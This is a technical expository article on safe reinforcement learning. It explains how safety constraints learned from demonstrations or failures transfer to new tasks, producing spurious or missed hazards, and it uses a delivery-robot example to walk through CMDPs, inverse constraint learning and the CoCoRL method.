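# Negative transfer of learned safety constraints: spurious hazards, over-conservatism and missed dangers

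## What a learned constraint is and how its transfer can fail

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules on what the agent may do along the way. Engineers can write some of these rules by hand, such as that a robot arm must not exceed the torque its motors can bear. Others are hard to put into a formula, or so obvious to people that nobody thinks to write them down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. An agent can learn such a rule instead, and the rule is called a learned constraint if the agent keeps it separate from the reward.

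Plates should stay whole in every kitchen task, so a robot that learns not to break them in one task (the source task) should be able to reuse that constraint in another (the target task). But the learned constraint may differ slightly from the intended rule. For example, if all the plates in the first kitchen were white, the robot may have learned to associate whiteness with fragility. In the next kitchen, it would then avoid white objects that cannot break, or knock over fragile blue ones.

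For example, a delivery robot in an office building can take three routes. Route A earns a reward of 10 but is dangerous because it crosses a wet floor, which is marked by a yellow warning sign. Route B is safe and earns 8. Route C runs through a storeroom, is also safe and earns 5. An expert who knows the building always drives the robot along B.

### The decision problem

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. It has states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities for which state follows which action, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To these it adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which gives each state and action a number for how much it counts against the constraint,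 and a limit $d$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

In words: collect as much reward as possible on average, while the average total cost stays under the limit.

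If we ignore discounting and assign a cost of 1 to each crossing of the wet floor and 0 to everything else, the robot takes A when there is no limit on cost and B when the limit is 0. With a limit of 0.1, it does best by taking A on one trip in ten and B on the others, for an average reward of 8.2. A limit of 0 is a hard constraint, and a limit above 0 is a soft constraint, which tolerates some violations if they are rare enough. The expert's behaviour fits a hard constraint.

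The limit can be written in other ways. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common formulations, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a cap on the cost at every step. The choice matters less for a hard constraint, because if costs are never negative and their expected total is 0, then with probability 1 the agent never incurs any.

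Much of the theory works with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits weighing less:

$$\rho_{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^{2}\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the numbers add up to 1. To get the expected total cost, multiply each $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by $c(s,a)$, add up, and divide by $1-\gamma$; the same goes for reward. (Kushwaha and colleagues, and also Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, leave out that division when they restate the limit. With a limit of 0 this is harmless. Otherwise it changes the limit.) Both totals are linear in $\rho_\pi$, so a small CMDP with known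 dynamics turns into a linear program, a kind of problem with efficient standard solutions. For the robot one fact is enough: the expert's policy has an occupancy of zero on the wet floor, and also in the storeroom.

Many algorithms handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that turns the constraint into a penalty. The agent maximises $r-\lambda c$, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy's cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under. Any $\lambda$ above 2 makes the delivery robot switch from A to B.

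### Demonstrations and failures

Learned constraints come from demonstrations or from the agent's own failures.

Inverse constraint learning infers the constraint an expert obeyed from recordings of the expert's behavior, usually together with the reward the expert was pursuing. When the inference uses reinforcement learning, it is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). Liu and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. The learner computes the best policy under its current constraint, compares it with the expert's, and forbids something that only its own policy visits. It repeats this until the two policies agree. For the delivery robot, this takes two rounds. With no constraint, the policy takes A, which the expert never does, so the learner forbids something on A. The policy then takes B, and the loop stops. The learner could have forbidden wet floors, yellow signs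 or everything but B, since all three constraints fit what the expert did.

A robot can learn from failure without an expert. It drives over the wet floor, falls, and records the fall. From enough of these records it can fit a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the chance of a later failure after a given action in a given state. The drawback is that the robot has to be allowed to fall.

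The two sources are less separate in practice than in theory. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that agents in ICRL usually explore while they learn, so they may violate the constraint they are trying to learn. Offline versions do not explore, but they use data recorded from policies that may already have violated it. Their method uses only safe demonstrations. It fits a local model of the system's dynamics, simulates alternatives that earn more reward than the expert's actions, and uses them in place of the missing violations. They also noted in October 2026 that ICRL methods have few theoretical guarantees of recovering the constraint accurately.

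### Spurious hazards and missed hazards

Let $F$ be the set of states and actions that are actually forbidden in the target task, and $\hat F$ the set that the learned constraint forbids there. A spurious hazard is a safe state or action that the constraint forbids, so it is in $\hat F$ but not in $F$. A missed hazard is a dangerous one that the constraint allows, so it is in $F$ but not in $\hat F$. Three target tasks for the delivery robot illustrate these errors.

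1. Someone in the same building wants a parcel taken to the storeroom; if the robot has learned to do nothing the expert did not do, the storeroom is a spurious hazard and the parcel never arrives.
2. In another building a yellow sign stands on a dry floor while a different floor is wet and has no sign; if the robot has learned to avoid signs, it shuns the dry floor (a spurious hazard) and drives onto the wet one (a missed hazard).
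3. A further building has an open stairwell, and since the source task contained nothing like it, the learned constraint may not cover it and the robot may drive over the edge.

Both sets refer to the target task, so a constraint that is entirely correct where the agent learned it can be wrong where the agent uses it. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that this can happen even when the learner has not confused signs or colours. An expert avoids trees and also every position from which hitting a tree has become unavoidable. Demonstrations cannot distinguish the trees from these other positions, and they prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set containing both. They then trained learners on about 200 navigation tasks around a round obstacle, once with a simulated car-like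 robot that could turn and change speed sharply and once with a sluggish one. The learned constraints resembled the computed sets of positions from which a collision was unavoidable, and the sluggish robot's set was larger. If the nimble robot is given the sluggish robot's constraint, it will avoid places from which it could easily have escaped. These hazards are spurious for the nimble robot, although the learner made no mistake in treating them as real for the sluggish one.

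A learner that forbids more when in doubt will miss fewer dangers but invent more. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) builds this trade-off into its objective, which balances being conservative against making rewarding but possibly unsafe behaviour more likely. But reducing one error need not increase the other. The robot that avoids signs commits both errors, and a better understanding of what was wrong with route A would correct both.

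The definitions are precise only for hard constraints. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under a soft constraint, an acceptable policy may visit any state and action, as long as costly visits are rare or discounted enough to keep the total cost down. A soft constraint therefore assigns higher or lower costs instead of forbidding states and actions outright, and the two errors become costs that are too high or too low.

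### When an error does harm

A wrong entry in $\hat F$ may not matter until the reward changes. Suppose the learner has wrongly put the storeroom off limits. Nobody would notice in the source task, where the reward is 5 for C and 8 for B, because the robot has no reason to go through the storeroom. Once the parcel is added, it does have a reason. Kim and colleagues make the more general point that a constraint forbidding everything the expert didn't do is likely to transfer badly when the reward changes.

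The occupancy measure makes this precise. Assume a hard constraint and an agent that finds the best policy its constraint allows. If the best truly safe policy has zero occupancy on the spurious hazards, the learned constraint still permits it and the agent loses no reward. If the policy the agent settles on has zero occupancy on the missed hazards, it does nothing forbidden. Both conditions depend on where the target task puts its rewards, not on how many states the learner got wrong. A mistake about a single doorway can therefore stop every delivery, even though a constraint that is wrong about half the building can be harmless.

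Yue and colleagues prove a similar safety guarantee for hard constraints. A cost function inferred by ICRL keeps the agent away from any action that would have earned more than the expert's choice in both the source task and the target task. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that would earn more only in the target task, such as entering the open stairwell if it lies on a short cut.

The argument assumes that the agent has finished learning and always moves where it intends to. An agent that is still exploring enters places that its final policy would avoid, and a robot on an uneven floor may slide into them. Missed hazards can therefore cause damage even when the agent would gain no reward by crossing them.

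### Negative transfer and its baseline

Negative transfer means that an agent does worse in the target task with transferred knowledge than without it. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits Rosenstein and colleagues with first finding the effect in experiments, where transfer between tasks that were too dissimilar hurt performance. It occurs in reinforcement learning even without constraints. In *Reset & Distill* (2024), two standard algorithms learned a simulated task of pushing an object past a wall almost perfectly from scratch, but succeeded much less often when they had first been trained on certain other tasks. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), a review, adds that negative transfer on a physical robot may cause damaging behaviour or make training take longer than starting from scratch.

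"Without it" needs care. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define the condition as

$$R_T\big(A(S,T)\big) > R_T\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big),$$

where $A$ is a learning algorithm, $S$ the source data, $T$ the target data and $R_T$ the expected error in the target task. The same algorithm stands on both sides. Against the best algorithm anyone could have used on the target data, a shortfall might come from the choice of algorithm and have nothing to do with the source. Wang and colleagues wrote this for classification, but it adapts: run the same reinforcement learner with the same experience of the target task, once with the learned constraint and once with none.

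Safe reinforcement learning measures reward and cost separately, and transfer can affect them differently. In the storeroom task, the constraint is clearly harmful, since only the robot without it delivers the parcel safely. In the building with the misplaced sign, suppose the best route crosses the dry floor and the second best crosses the wet floor. A robot without the constraint takes the dry route safely. A robot that avoids signs takes the wet route, earns less reward and falls over, so transfer is negative for both reward and cost. A missed hazard such as the stairwell need not be negative transfer, because a robot with no constraint drives into it too. It becomes negative transfer if the constraint has displaced some caution that the robot would otherwise have had.

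Whether transfer counts as negative also depends on how much the agent already knows about the target task. Wang and colleagues observe that with no labelled target data, the baseline is so weak that transfer can hardly do worse, while with plenty of it, even a slightly different source can hurt. So the same constraint might help a robot that is new to a building but hinder it after a year of collecting data there.

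Experiments on constraint transfer often use another measure, which is how close the agent comes to one with perfect knowledge. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) used a cost function learned from feedback on a simple simulated robot, Point, to train a robot with a different body, Doggo, to reach goals. The cost function deliberately excluded information about the robot's own body. Doggo's average return was 1.20, against 1.45 with the true cost function, and its average cost was 37.3, against 40.9. Given three runs each and a wide spread, the paper fairly calls the results "comparable", and the transfer worked.

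*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) transferred constraints learned on a simulated walking robot to the Point robot and to a copy of the walker with two legs disabled. Under the constraints from two baseline methods, agents reached zero cost but not expert-level reward. Agents reached both only under the constraints from the paper's own method. The baseline results are consistent with over-conservatism, meaning reward lost or tasks left undone because of spurious hazards or exaggerated risk. These results would show negative transfer only if the agents would have done better with no constraint at all, which is a separate question.

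### Four views on what to carry over

Researchers disagree about what the delivery robot should carry over to the next building. One view is that it should allow only behaviour that demonstrations have shown to be safe, meaning route B and whatever it can assemble from such recordings. A second is that it should forbid only what the expert gave up reward to avoid, which rules out something on route A but still allows the storeroom. A third is that it should carry over a failure predictor trained on falls and near-falls, and use it to assess the new floors. A fourth is that it should carry over its uncertainty along with the constraint, and treat both the sign and the water as suspect until it has evidence to distinguish them.

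## Why demonstrations do not settle what is forbidden

The recordings of route B are compatible with many different rules, and the four views are four ways of choosing among them. The recordings do settle some things if we assume that the learner knows the reward and that the expert is optimal, meaning that it earns as much as the true constraint permits. Route A has a reward of 10 and the expert takes route B for 8, so A must break the constraint somewhere. The expert also stays out of the storeroom, but this is no evidence of whether the storeroom is forbidden, because route C, which goes through it, has a reward of only 5 and the expert would have avoided it anyway.

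More generally, the expert's behaviour is optimal under any constraint that permits everything the expert does and blocks every alternative with a higher reward. However much two such constraints disagree about the rest of the building, observing more trips along B cannot distinguish them.

### The feasible cost set

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gather the cost functions that could explain an expert into one object, the feasible cost set. Yue and colleagues took it over in 2025 for their work on transfer. Let $V^r(s)$ be the expected total discounted reward of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows the expert's policy $\pi_E$. Let $Q^r(s,a)$ be the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the expert only afterwards. The difference $\mathrm{Adv}^r(s,a)=Q^r(s,a)-V^r(s)$ is the advantage of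 $a$, or how much the expert would gain by deviating once. $V^c$ and $Q^c$ are the corresponding totals for cost. A cost function belongs to the set if and only if it meets these conditions for every state and action:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{(i)}\quad & \text{if } \pi_E(a\mid s)>0, && Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s)=0;\\
\text{(ii)}\quad & \text{if } \pi_E(a\mid s)=0 \text{ and } \mathrm{Adv}^r(s,a)>0, && Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s)>0;\\
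\text{(iii)}\quad & \text{if } \pi_E(a\mid s)=0 \text{ and } \mathrm{Adv}^r(s,a)\le 0, && Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s)\le 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

To apply this to the delivery robot, treat the choice of route as a single action and the constraint as hard.

Case (i) covers what the expert does. The expert obeys the constraint, so its total cost is 0. No cost is negative, so B's cost is also 0.

Case (ii) covers the higher-reward actions that the expert avoids. The advantage of A is 10 − 8 = 2. If A had zero cost, the expert could have switched to it and earned more reward without breaking any rule, so the expert would not be optimal. A must therefore have a positive cost. Any positive value works, because a limit of 0 rules out a cost of 0.01 as well as a cost of 100.

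Case (iii) covers everything else the expert avoids. The advantage of C is 5 − 8 = −3, and the condition gives C a cost of 0. Optimality doesn't imply this, because the expert prefers B to C whatever C costs, a point made in the 2024 proof itself. The 0 comes from the 2024 definition of the set, which also requires cost functions to penalise as few state-action pairs as possible. The 2025 paper repeats the lemma but defines the set to include every cost function under which the expert is optimal, so case (iii) does not follow and the storeroom could have any cost.

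Requiring the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behavior is a reasonable way to pick one explanation out of many, but it is still a choice. If the storeroom has rotten floorboards, that constraint will not cover them.

A path the expert never takes isn't necessarily forbidden, even if it has the same reward as the expert's path. In an informal remark, Yue and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a path with the same reward as the expert's, but no overlap with it, must violate the constraint. This conflicts with their own case (iii), which covers equal rewards, and it doesn't follow from optimality. If a fourth corridor also had a reward of 8, the expert might have chosen B by a single coin toss and used it ever since. The remark would hold for an expert known to spread its trips over all the equally good safe routes.

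For soft constraints the lemma requires a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state. This rules out the delivery robot's best policy under a limit of 0.1, which mixes A and B and has an expected cost of 0.1. A costs 1 and B costs 0, so neither action satisfies case (i). A learner who watches such an expert can infer something about the average cost of its actions, but needs further information to work out the cost of each one.

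The lemma also assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy in states the expert never reaches, which recordings don't show. In their analysis, Yue and colleagues let the learner pick any state and see what the expert would do there. Suppose the sign stands a few metres before the water. Such a learner could place the expert between the two and watch whether it drives on. If the expert turned back even though driving on would bring more reward, the learner could conclude that the water is forbidden. Recordings of route B never show the expert between the sign and the water.

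### How much of a forbidden region a learner can prove

A whole avoided route is harder to interpret than a single avoided action, because it may break the constraint at any point along the way. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) worked out how precisely a learner can locate the violation. Their learner is given how the robot moves, where each trip starts and ends, and what the expert is trying to minimise, such as path length (in effect, a negative reward). It samples trajectories that are shorter than the expert's and that the robot could physically have followed. If the expert is optimal, each of these must pass through something forbidden. The learner then divides the space into cells and labels each one 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe, so that every cell along a demonstrated trajectory is 0 and at least one cell along each shorter trajectory is 1.

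On route A the only doubtful items are the sign and the water, so the learner knows that

$$o_{\text{sign}}+o_{\text{water}}\ge 1 .$$

Knowing that the route is unsafe rules out only the possibility that the sign and the water are both harmless. Either or both may be forbidden. Longer routes are even less informative. If a route crosses ten cells whose status is unknown, learning that it is unsafe rules out only one of the 1,024 ways to label them. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample trajectories that differ from a demonstration at a single point, so that only that point can make them unsafe.

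To find the cells that must be unsafe, the method assumes that each cell in turn is safe and runs a solver to check whether any labelling still fits the data. If none does, the cell is unsafe under every constraint that could explain the expert's demonstrations, so it belongs to the subset that the method guarantees to be unsafe.

In a small example, a grid of 5 by 5 cells has a U-shaped forbidden region. There are $2^{25}$ conceivable forbidden sets, about 34 million. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and taking into account the shorter paths that the expert passed up leaves 3. These three disagree about two cells, and no further task could show which is correct, because no task offers a shorter path that goes through only one of the two. The ambiguity is the same as in the example of the sign and the water.

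Chou and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed subset lies within the outer rim of the forbidden region. The learner can be certain that a point is forbidden only if it knows that every other point on the trajectory is safe, including the points just before and after. That point is therefore at most one step from a safe point. If the delivery robot moves half a metre per time step and the puddle is three metres across, no set of demonstrations can prove that the middle of the puddle is forbidden. With continuous motion, demonstrations can prove only that the puddle's edge is forbidden.

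A complete rim would keep out the same robot, which can't reach the middle without crossing the rim. It would not protect a robot with a longer stride or one placed in the middle. The learner also seldom gets a complete rim, for two reasons.

How much a learner can infer from a demonstration depends on what the expert is minimising and how the robot moves. If the expert minimises path length, the learner learns nothing from a straight demonstration, because there was no shorter path for the expert to reject. The learner also can't prove much about individual cells along a long straight edge, because no shorter path clips just one of them. If the robot can get from one point to the next by only one sequence of controls, the expert had no alternative, so its choice there gives the learner no information. A learner can therefore prove less from the demonstrations of a sluggish robot than from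 those of an agile one.

Dividing continuous motion into time steps lets the learner mark cells inside the forbidden region, but it can also lead the learner to mark safe cells as forbidden. A sampled path can clip the region between two time steps. The learner has only the recorded points, so it concludes that one of them must be unsafe and may mark a safe one. This can't happen if every grid cell is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe and every path has a recorded point in each cell it crosses. Without the second condition, Chou and colleagues guarantee only that the marked cells lie within the forbidden region plus a margin as wide as the distance the system could cover during a sampled stretch of the path. In their simulation of a car, where trajectories lasted up to 14.1 seconds, the method produced spurious hazards by marking a cluster of safe cells beside the obstacle, even though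 the reward was correct.

When the data don't determine what is forbidden, the learner needs an additional assumption. Chou and colleagues add a preference for giving neighbouring cells the same label. In one simulation this recovered a U-shaped region without error, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result. In another experiment, a robot had to cross hilly ground without slipping on steep slopes. One demonstration was enough to recover the permitted slope exactly, but the researchers had told the learner in advance that the constraint could depend only on slope. An engineer could resolve the ambiguity between the sign and the water in the same way, by telling the delivery robot that only wetness matters.

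### When the learner misjudges the expert

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how much the expert values each route. Now suppose that the floor on route A is dry and that the expert values A at only 7, perhaps because the corridor passes a meeting room and people complain about the noise. B is worth 8, so the expert prefers it even without a constraint. A learner who believes that A is worth 10 computes an advantage of 2 instead of −1, so it applies case (ii) and forbids a safe corridor. This mistake will hurt its performance as soon as a target task puts a parcel in that corridor.

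The size of an error in the reward matters less than whether it changes the sign of the advantage. If A is wet and worth 10, a learner who values it at 9 still reaches the right conclusion. A learner who values it at 7 has no reason to infer a constraint. If that learner forbids only what the demonstrations require, it will let the robot drive onto the wet floor. A wrong reward can therefore lead a learner to infer a spurious hazard or miss a real one.

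Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that ICRL methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is observable. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) lists its assumption of a known reward as a limitation for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues still make this assumption in the main setting of their October 2026 paper and leave unknown rewards to an appendix.

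A learner can instead infer the demonstrator's objective and the constraint together, but it will then be certain of less. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, observe that a learner rarely knows exactly what the demonstrator is optimising. Their method can recover both the objective and the constraint, and a robot can then query whether any point is guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe, or unsure. Suppose the delivery robot knows only that route A is worth between 7 and 11 to the expert. Only some values in that range imply a constraint, so the robot should classify A as unsure. If the range is 9 to 11, every value implies a constraint, so A is still forbidden.

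An expert who plans badly can mislead the learner in the same way. Suppose the floor on A is dry again and A really is worth 10, but the expert has never tried it. The learner assumes that the expert would not give up 2 without a reason, so it forbids the corridor. The 2022 paper on soft constraints hypothesizes that, given suboptimal demonstrations, its own method would learn different constraints that make those demonstrations optimal.

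Chou and colleagues had already proposed a safeguard in 2018. If the expert may fall short of the best safe behaviour by a known percentage, only alternatives that beat the expert by more than that percentage count as evidence. For the delivery robot, a margin of 10 per cent means that the best safe route has a reward of at most 8.8, so A, with a reward of 10, must still be forbidden. With a margin of 25 per cent, the best safe route could have a reward of 10, so the expert's avoidance of A does not show that A is forbidden. They point out that a learner with a wide margin may learn very little.

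They also tried a graded version on people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. If a person's path had cost $c$, the learner treated any path with a cost below $0.9c$ as certainly unsafe. Between $0.9c$ and $c$, the probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The reconstructed constraint had the largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some of the labels were bound to be wrong.

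The 2020 method relaxes the demand on the expert differently, by assuming only that no small change to the demonstrated path would improve it. This assumption fits most people better, but it supports fewer conclusions. Route A is not a small change to route B, so a demonstration of B that is only locally optimal gives no evidence about A.

### Three roots of the ambiguity

We can't tell whether the storeroom is forbidden, because the source task gave the expert no reason to go there. Other tasks can supply the missing coverage, though a whole building may take many of them. If somebody asks the expert to deliver a parcel to the storeroom and it goes in, its path through the room is safe. If it gives up the reward instead, something about the trip is forbidden.

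Skilled demonstrators can reveal less about a task's constraints, because they tend to make only the movements the task requires. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with mechanical constraints, such as whether a part slides along a rail or swings on a hinge. A single recorded movement may fit several of these constraints. Force readings could help to tell them apart, but a skilled demonstrator may never make the contact that would produce a useful reading. The robot in that work therefore explores on its own, which is easier to permit with a drawer than with a hazard such as a wet floor.

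A wrong model of the expert is harder to notice, because it produces a definite answer instead of leaving the question open. The learner marks the dry corridor on route A as forbidden, with no uncertainty. More recordings won't correct the mistake, because the expert will keep avoiding A for its own reasons and the learner will count every trip as confirmation. The learner needs better information about what the expert wants or how well it plans, or a method that can leave A undecided.

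Even with a correct reward, an optimal expert and demonstrations from every room, a learner cannot tell whether the sign or the water is forbidden. In the source building, every wet floor has a sign and every sign stands on a wet floor, so a rule against signs and a rule against water forbid the same places. More trips through that building would not rule out either one. This can lead to causal confusion, in which the learner relies on a feature that merely accompanied the expert's reason. To tell the rules apart, the learner needs a case that separates the two features, such as a sign on a dry floor that the expert drives past, or an unmarked puddle that it avoids even though doing so lowers its reward.

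Features that always occur together are a particular problem for transfer, because two rules that agree everywhere in the source task can disagree everywhere in the target task. The safety guarantee that Yue and colleagues prove for transferred costs does not prevent this, because it applies only to state-action pairs that the two tasks share, and a new building has new floors. The robot has to decide which of them resemble the floor on route A, and its decision depends on whether it uses the sign or the water to compare them.

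## The view that only behaviour shown to be safe should be allowed

The delivery robot cannot tell whether the sign or the water rules out route A, and it has no evidence about the storeroom. The most cautious response is to allow only what the demonstrations have shown to be safe. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this response into an algorithm, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), and proves what the algorithm can and cannot guarantee.

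CoCoRL requires neither the experts' rewards nor a model of the environment. The experts may each have pursued a different reward, and even pursued it badly, as long as they stayed safe. Because CoCoRL doesn't infer constraints from what an expert gave up, it can't wrongly forbid a dry corridor that the expert avoided only because of the noise.

### Why a mixture of safe behaviour is safe

The method describes every state and action by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as whether the floor is wet or how fast the robot is moving. The feature expectations of a policy are its average discounted totals of these numbers:

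$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

CoCoRL allows several constraints and assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, $c_j(s,a)=w_j^{\top}\phi(s,a)$, with weights $w_j$ and a limit $d_j$ that the learner isn't given. The expected total cost of a policy is then $w_j^{\top}\mu(\pi)$, so a policy is safe if $w_j^{\top}\mu(\pi)\le d_j$ for every $j$.

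Suppose that $k$ experts followed safe policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$. Take any weighted average of their feature expectations, with weights $\alpha_i\ge 0$ that add up to 1. Its cost is

$$w_j^{\top}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\mu(\pi_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,w_j^{\top}\mu(\pi_i)\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,d_j=d_j .$$

So the average stays within every limit, whatever the unknown weights and limits are. The convex hull of the experts' points is the set of all their weighted averages. Any policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is therefore safe, as Theorem 1 of the paper states.

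The averaging applies to whole trips. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between two experts before it sets off, then follows that expert to the end, has exactly the average of their feature expectations. If it tosses the coin again at every step, its feature expectations can differ from that average, and it may hit a pillar by switching between an expert who passes it on the left and one who passes it on the right.

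To build the hull, the learner adds up the discounted features along each recorded trip and averages these totals over each expert's trips, which gives one point per expert. It then computes the hull of these points as a set of linear inequalities $a_l^{\top}x\le b_l$. Each inequality becomes a constraint with cost $a_l^{\top}\phi(s,a)$ and limit $b_l$. Adding the reward of any target task gives a new CMDP, which an ordinary algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can solve. The points are estimates because the number of recordings is finite. If each feature's average total is off by at most $\varepsilon$, a policy in the estimated hull can exceed a limit by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

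Both the strictness of this constraint and its safety guarantee depend on the features. With one feature for each state-action pair, $\mu(\pi)$ is the occupancy measure up to the factor $1-\gamma$, and the robot may go only where some expert went. If the features record only wetness and speed, the robot may enter the storeroom as long as its totals for wetness and speed stay in the hull. If there are separate features for signs, water and open edges, and every expert has a total of 0 on all three, the robot must also keep all three at 0. It then avoids the wet floor and the stairwell, but it also avoids the dry floor with the sign. Without a feature for edges, the constraint doesn't rule out driving into the stairwell.

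### Why the learner cannot allow more

The best argument for the view is Corollary 1 of the paper, which shows that the hull is the largest set whose safety the demonstrations can guarantee. The true limits might run exactly along the edges of the hull, in which case every demonstration would be safe and any point outside the hull would be unsafe. The experts' behaviour doesn't rule that out, because an expert at a corner of the hull would be optimal for some reward, and the learner doesn't know which rewards the experts had.

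The corollary therefore applies to every learner with the same information, whatever its algorithm. A learner that allows a policy outside the hull has either made a further assumption or taken a risk.

In an example with two features, let $x_1$ be the discounted time the robot spends on ramps and $x_2$ the time it spends in crowded corridors, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One expert's trips average (0.2, 0.6) and another's (0.6, 0.2). The hull is the straight line between these points. It includes their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4), so the learner allows any policy with those totals, including one that neither expert ever followed.

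It doesn't allow (0.1, 0.1), which looks absurd, since that policy spends less time on ramps and less time in crowds than either expert. And if both features can only add cost, so that their weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are not negative, the policy is certainly safe:

$$0.1\,w_1+0.1\,w_2\;\le\;0.2\,w_1+0.6\,w_2\;\le\;d .$$

But suppose $x_1$ is the time the robot flashes a warning light, $x_2$ is the time it beeps, and the building requires $x_1+x_2\ge 0.5$ so that people see or hear it coming. Both experts comply with a total of 0.8, but the policy at (0.1, 0.1) breaks the rule with a total of 0.2. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a learner that has only the numbers must reject the policy.

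The practical extensions in the paper's appendices do not change this. Two points in a plane give a hull with no area, and the rule for that case restricts the policy to the line through them, $x_1+x_2=0.8$, which excludes (0.1, 0.1). Another extension separates policies guaranteed to be safe from uncertain ones, and (0.1, 0.1) is uncertain. An engineer who knows that ramps and crowds can only add cost could do better by enlarging the hull to include every point that has no more of either feature than some point already in it. The inequality above shows that this enlargement is safe, which doesn't contradict Corollary 1 because the corollary allows weights of either sign.

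### How many demonstrations it takes

The hull grows as experts with other aims add their points. Lindner and colleagues define regret as the reward still lost by staying within the hull, which is the reward of the best truly safe policy minus that of the best policy in the hull. They prove in Theorem 3 that regret goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate, if each expert is exactly optimal and the experts' rewards come from the same distribution as the target task's reward.

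This follows from the geometry of the truly safe region, which has flat sides and a finite number of corners. If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, some corner has the highest reward, so each optimal expert reveals a corner (ignoring ties). A new task has no regret if its best corner has already been revealed.

If a corner is best with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ experts all miss it and the new task then needs it is $p(1-p)^k$, which is at most $1/(ek)$, where $e\approx 2.718$. With $N$ corners, the chance of any regret is at most $N/(ek)$. For a safe region with four corners, 30 demonstrations bring this below 5 per cent. A box in 20 dimensions has about a million corners, and guaranteeing the same level by this bound takes nearly 8 million demonstrations. Fewer may be enough in practice, because most tasks may share a few corners.

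Theorem 4 replaces the perfect expert with a noisy one, who chooses among safe policies with a probability that rises exponentially with their reward. Its proof has a gap because it treats a probability density as a probability. When policies form a continuum, a noisy expert has zero probability of choosing a corner exactly. A weaker result still holds, because the expert sometimes comes arbitrarily close to each corner. The regret therefore shrinks towards zero, but it need not reach zero after any finite number of demonstrations.

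The condition on the rewards matters most for transfer. If nobody ever asked the experts to fetch anything from the storeroom, a reward for collecting a parcel there is outside the distribution, and neither theorem guarantees that the robot will ever be able to collect it. Theorem 1 has no such condition, so CoCoRL is safe from the first demonstration, but it becomes useful only as the demonstrations come to resemble the robot's future tasks.

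### Experiments on transfer

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in gridworlds, which are simulated grids of square cells, and in a driving simulation with several constraints, where a car had to get through an intersection among other cars. In the gridworlds, they first used the learned constraints for the original tasks, then for new goals in the same grid, and then in a grid with the same structure where moves had different effects. The constraints stayed safe across different tasks and environments. The comparison methods, which used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards from the demonstrations, often got little reward and learned unsafe policies.

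The comparison supports keeping a shared constraint separate from the reward. The paper also supports this with a proof that in some CMDPs no single penalty works for every task. The comparison provides less evidence about whether the constraint should be this strict, because none of the other methods tested learned a less strict constraint.

Theorem 1 explains why the move to another environment worked. The inequalities refer to features, so a policy in the hull is also safe in a new building if the same features have the same weights and limits there. But the new building may have no policy in the hull. If every possible trip there has $x_1+x_2\ge 0.9$, the constraint from the two experts above rules out every policy.

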